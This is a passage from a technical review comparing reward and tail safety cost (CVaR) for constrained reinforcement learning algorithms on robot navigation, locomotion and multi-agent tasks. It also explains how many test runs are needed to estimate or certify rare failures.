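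In the three navigation tasks, a simulated robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and each violation adds 1 to its cost. The five algorithms all limit average episode cost, with a budget of 25. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated one to four training runs for each combination in the table. They tested every final policy on 100 new episodes and averaged the ten highest costs, which estimates CVaR with a tail fraction of 0.1.

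| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
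| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. But in eight of the table's nine rows, the average cost over all episodes also exceeded the budget, so most of the algorithms missed the limit they were trained to meet. CPO on PointGoal1 met that limit but still had a high tail cost, averaging 19 over all episodes and 139 over the worst tenth. Those worst episodes account for almost three quarters of its total cost, compared with a quarter for SAC-Lagrangian on the same task.

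A fourth task, PointPush1, has two more clean cases. SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76, and Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, had 20 and 204. In both, nearly all the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes. The robot also earned very little reward in all three clean cases (2.9, 0 and −0.1).

### Tighter constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1. Under the first, the robot learns which states it can still stay safe from, and pursues reward only in those states. The second adds the remaining budget to the state, as in Sauté RL. The third raises the Lagrange multiplier according to the tail of recent episode costs instead of their average. The fourth predicts 32 quantiles of future cost for each action and penalises the highest ones.

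None of the 16 constrained settings with comparable tests met the tail limit. Heavier penalties drove reward towards zero but left the tail cost above about 130, more than five times the budget. The third and fourth kinds failed in the same way on PointButton1, with tail costs between 200 and 420.

The robot lost its reward and stayed unsafe, so the lost reward was not a trade for safety. If it starts clear of the hazards, it would also earn nothing by standing still but would incur no safety cost, so training missed an obviously safer policy. Other single-agent methods did better on similar tasks. In the goal-driving tests described earlier, SteinGate and the CVaR limit of Lee and colleagues controlled safety costs while giving up about 40% of the reward. Neither used the test of Tetteh and Fleming, but a loss of that size is probably a better estimate of how much reward tail safety takes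 away among hazards than a total loss.

The results were very different for running robots, which pay 1 for every step above a speed limit. OQ-SAC penalises the upper quarter of the predicted cost quantiles at a fixed price, and explores actions that might turn out better than expected:

| | OQ-SAC: reward | Worst tenth | SAC-Lagrangian: reward | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
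| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC met the tail limit of 25 in every training run on the first three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. Its reward on the first three tasks was 9% to 25% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's. SAC-Lagrangian also met the tail limit on Ant and Walker2d, although it only limits the average.

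OQ-SAC met the tail limit on HalfCheetah and Hopper even without its tail penalty. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced that penalty with one on average cost, its reward on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. Lowering the average budget also worked in most cases. Guaranteeing a tail cost of 25 for every possible distribution would require an average budget of 2.5, but SAC-Lagrangian met the tail limit with a budget of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper. Its reward on HalfCheetah was 1,693, 41% below OQ-SAC's, but on Hopper it earned 1,000, more than the 877 OQ-SAC earned with its tail penalty. PPO-Lagrangian earned 1,319 on Hopper with a budget of 5, but it didn't meet the tail limit on HalfCheetah with any budget they tried. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

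### Safe episodes that also earn reward

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference to how often safe episodes occur and how much reward they earn. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of test episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, and the median reward in those episodes was above 2,900 on both tasks. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

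Part of this explanation is true by definition, because a CVaR limit implies a chance constraint: no policy can meet the tail limit unless at least 90% of its episodes are safe. That isn't sufficient either, as a test with different numbers of hazards on PointGoal1 shows:

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
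| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With two hazards, six of the 100 episodes exceeded the budget, and their average cost must have been at least 177 to produce that tail cost. With one hazard, the policy earned a high reward and its average cost was at most 26.6, probably well below the budget, but its tail cost was 40.9. This policy is the most likely example here of a useful policy whose average cost doesn't reveal a high tail cost, though this result also comes from one training run.

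With eight hazards, the reward was 27.7 in safe episodes and about 26.3 in the others, so exceeding the budget brought no extra reward. But the safe episodes may have been those in which no hazard lay on the direct route, so their reward doesn't show what an agent would earn if it had to go around the hazards every time.

*BCPPO* compares seven single-agent methods on five tasks with the same costs, budgets and training time, five runs each. Here tail limits were cheap in navigation and expensive in locomotion, the reverse of what Tetteh and Fleming found. In this table, CPPO gives extra weight to the costliest runs, while PPO-Lagrangian limits the average. Tail cost is the cost per step in the worst of 20 test episodes:

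| | CPPO: reward | Tail cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal1 | 17.1 | 0.05 | 18.8 | 2.01 |
| Button1 | 14.2 | 0.28 | 14.8 | 1.35 |
| Hopper | 607 | 0.009 | 3,498 | 0.099 |
| Ant | 910 | 0.067 | 3,943 | 0.540 |

Different definitions of cost probably explain the reversal. In *BCPPO*, cost comes from strong actions and an occasional penalty for unusually large sensor readings, not directly from hazards. A robot can reach a goal with gentle actions, but it can hardly run fast with them. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, a robot could run just below the speed limit, while the hazards may have lain where the reward was. So tail safety seems to reduce reward substantially when the agent has to incur cost to earn it, whatever the type of task.

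The results also depend on the algorithm. WCSAC, another method with a tail limit, earned a reward of 3,129 on Hopper with a tail cost of 0.016, but on Ant its reward was negative and its tail cost was the highest of all seven methods. CPPO also had a lower average cost than PPO-Lagrangian on all these tasks, so a tighter limit on average cost might have achieved some of the same reduction in tail cost.

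### When safe runs need coordination

If this explanation is right, teams should have to give up a lot of reward or collect a lot of data to meet a tail limit when a safe and productive run requires every agent to do its part. Suppose any agent's lapse puts the run over budget. Under a CVaR limit with a tail fraction of 0.1, an agent working alone may then lapse in at most 10% of runs, while each agent in a team of ten may lapse in only about 1% if their lapses are independent.

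Tail limits can also keep agents from learning to cooperate. Suppose two robots can safely lift a heavy load together for a high reward, but if only one lifts, the load falls at a cost of 100. If the average cost over all runs is limited to 20, a robot that always lifts can tolerate a partner that fails to lift in 20% of runs, but only 2% if the same limit applies to the average over the worst tenth of runs. Early in training, partners act randomly and fail to lift far more often than 2% of the time. Each robot therefore learns not to lift, and neither gets enough practice to become reliable.

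Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem for risk in reward. Agents adapt too cautiously to erratic partners and settle for a poor joint policy, as the risk-averse teams that hunted hares did. The researchers propose making agents optimistic, so that they give more weight to an action's good outcomes. A team might be optimistic about reward and still limit the tail of its costs, but it is unclear whether this would work.

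There is closer evidence from a team with a limit on average cost. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, simulate three robots that push a package past obstacles to a goal. If the package gets too close to an obstacle, one robot may need to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. Charging all three equally gives them no reason to behave differently. SafeDiSTL instead divides the charge according to how strongly each robot's action affected the closest approach during the run. These are the results with one obstacle:

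| | Safe runs | Runs that reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety limit | 10.4% | 75.7% | 8.8% |
| Equal charges | 74.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Charges by influence | 82.0% | 42.2% | 35.6% |

When the agents shared the penalty equally, the team was usually safe because it hardly ever delivered the package. In another version, which penalized every unsafe step, at least half the runs were safe but none reached the goal, with one, two or three obstacles. Dividing the penalty better among the agents recovered much of the reward without changing the limit.

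With three obstacles, charging by influence kept only 17.4% of runs safe, compared with 50% to 71% for the versions with equal charges, and only 3.5% of runs were both safe and successful. In a traffic-control task, SafeDiSTL and equal charges both kept congestion rare, but SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as a team without a limit, compared with 79% for equal charges. Equal charges may be enough when the agents can all contribute to safety in the same way, for example by letting fewer cars into the centre.

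Risk aversion doesn't always reduce reward. In *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025), greater risk aversion reduced violations with hardly any loss of performance for two or three agents, but it lowered performance with four. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) reports that two risk-averse agents chasing a third earned more reward, with less variation, than agents using either of two standard methods. But the risk-neutral version of the same algorithm ended up with similar reward, so risk aversion probably did not cause the gain.

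### What studies of teams have measured

No multi-agent study seems to make a comparison like Tetteh and Fleming's by reporting reward and the CVaR of episode cost for several trained teams. Tabas and colleagues tracked CVaR for two agents in a simple task, but they computed it over steps instead of runs. WCMASAC earned more reward than MACPO under a CVaR limit, but its published costs are averages. *Co2PO* (2026) measures the share of test episodes over budget, which leaves out how far over they are.

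The closest is Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, where five agents defend a simulated company network. Each time an agent takes a computer offline to restore it, the team pays 1, and its budget is 50 per episode. The study reports the average reward of the worst tenth of episodes, but not their average cost:

| | Reward | Reward, worst tenth | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
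|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (MAPPO-GAT) | −3,979 | −5,864 | 355.4 | 100% |
| Average limit (C-MAPPO-GAT) | −6,992 | −9,694 | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Average limit and tail terms (ACD3-GAT) | −8,144 | −11,074 | 48.2 | 13.8% |
| Doing nothing | −6,792 | −8,984 | 0 | 0% |

Doing nothing was better than both constrained teams on every measure. As with the robot among the hazards, the lost reward reflects the training more than it reflects how much reward safety requires giving up.

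ACD3-GAT is still a clear multi-agent example of a team that meets an average budget but violates a tail limit. Its average cost was within the budget of 50, but more than a tenth of its episodes exceeded 50, so the average cost of its worst tenth was also above 50. The excess may be tiny, because both constrained teams have a rule that blocks further restorations once the shared budget is used up. Five agents act at the same time, so the count can still jump from 49 to 54 in one step. If the rule works as described, the worst tenth cost between 50 and 54 on average, which is a far milder failure than a robot exceeding its budget many times over.

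### How many runs it takes to see the tail

An estimate of CVaR depends mainly on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. In a test of 100 episodes, that is ten episodes when $\alpha = 0.1$ and one when $\alpha = 0.01$. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 500 in 2% of episodes and nothing otherwise. Its CVaR for the worst tenth is 100, but 13% of 100-episode tests would contain no bad episode and give an estimate of zero. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) omits confidence intervals for the CVaR of total return because the estimates vary so much.

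Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, give a number of simulated runs that is enough for a reliable estimate. If a run's total cost lies between 0 and 1 and there is one limit, it is

$$N \ge \frac{4}{\alpha^2} \cdot \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

A policy whose estimated CVaR meets the limit then has a true CVaR at most $\varepsilon$ above the limit, except with probability $\delta$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 1,500 runs for the mean ($\alpha = 1$) and 148,000 for the worst tenth ($\alpha = 0.1$). The formula overestimates the number of runs needed, because only a fraction $\alpha$ of runs exceed the value at risk, so the standard error of the estimate is at most about $1/\sqrt{\alpha N}$. By that calculation, 4,000 runs bring the standard error for the worst tenth down to 0.05,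 and the number of runs needed grows only as $1/\alpha$.

The same shortage affects training. Tetteh and Fleming adjusted the multiplier using the CVaR of the last ten episodes, but this estimate was just the cost of the worst one. One of the teams that Silva tested learned only from the worst of every eight episodes. After 100 episodes, its average reward was −5,131 and the average over its worst tenth was −6,509. A team that learned from all its episodes did better on both measures, reaching −4,387 and −6,108 after the same amount of training. However, each team was trained only once, and the teams may also have differed in how they processed their observations.

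For events so rare that a test contains none, a simple rule gives an upper bound on their probability. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ episodes without a failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 100 such episodes, the bound is 3%. If a failed episode can cost 1,000, as when a robot breaks the speed limit at every step, the CVaR for the worst tenth could still be about 300. OQ-SAC's perfect score on HalfCheetah does not by itself establish that a policy meets the limit of 25. Establishing this would take about 1,200 failure-free episodes per policy.

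To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. The drones over Dallas would need just over a year to fly these back to back as real 18-minute missions. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs, and even a team ten times safer than required has a 26% chance of at least one failure in its first 30,000. Silva's two violations in 600 episodes are consistent with a true rate of about 1%, three times the measured rate, so the study rightly does not treat the result as a certified chance constraint.

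The runs must also be independent and representative. Neither a thousand flights on the same calm afternoon nor a simulator that draws each drone's weather separately provides much evidence about gusts.

With several agents, the bound holds for only one fixed set of policies. If one company retrains its drones, the other company's drones may fail more often even though their own policy hasn't changed, so the tests must be repeated. If two companies each have five versions of their policy in use, testing all 25 combinations takes 750,000 clean runs, 30,000 for each. The companies could instead draw a random combination for each of 30,000 runs, but if all of those were clean, they would only show that the average failure rate over the combinations is below 1 in 10,000. If all the failures came from one combination, it could still fail in 1 run out of 400.
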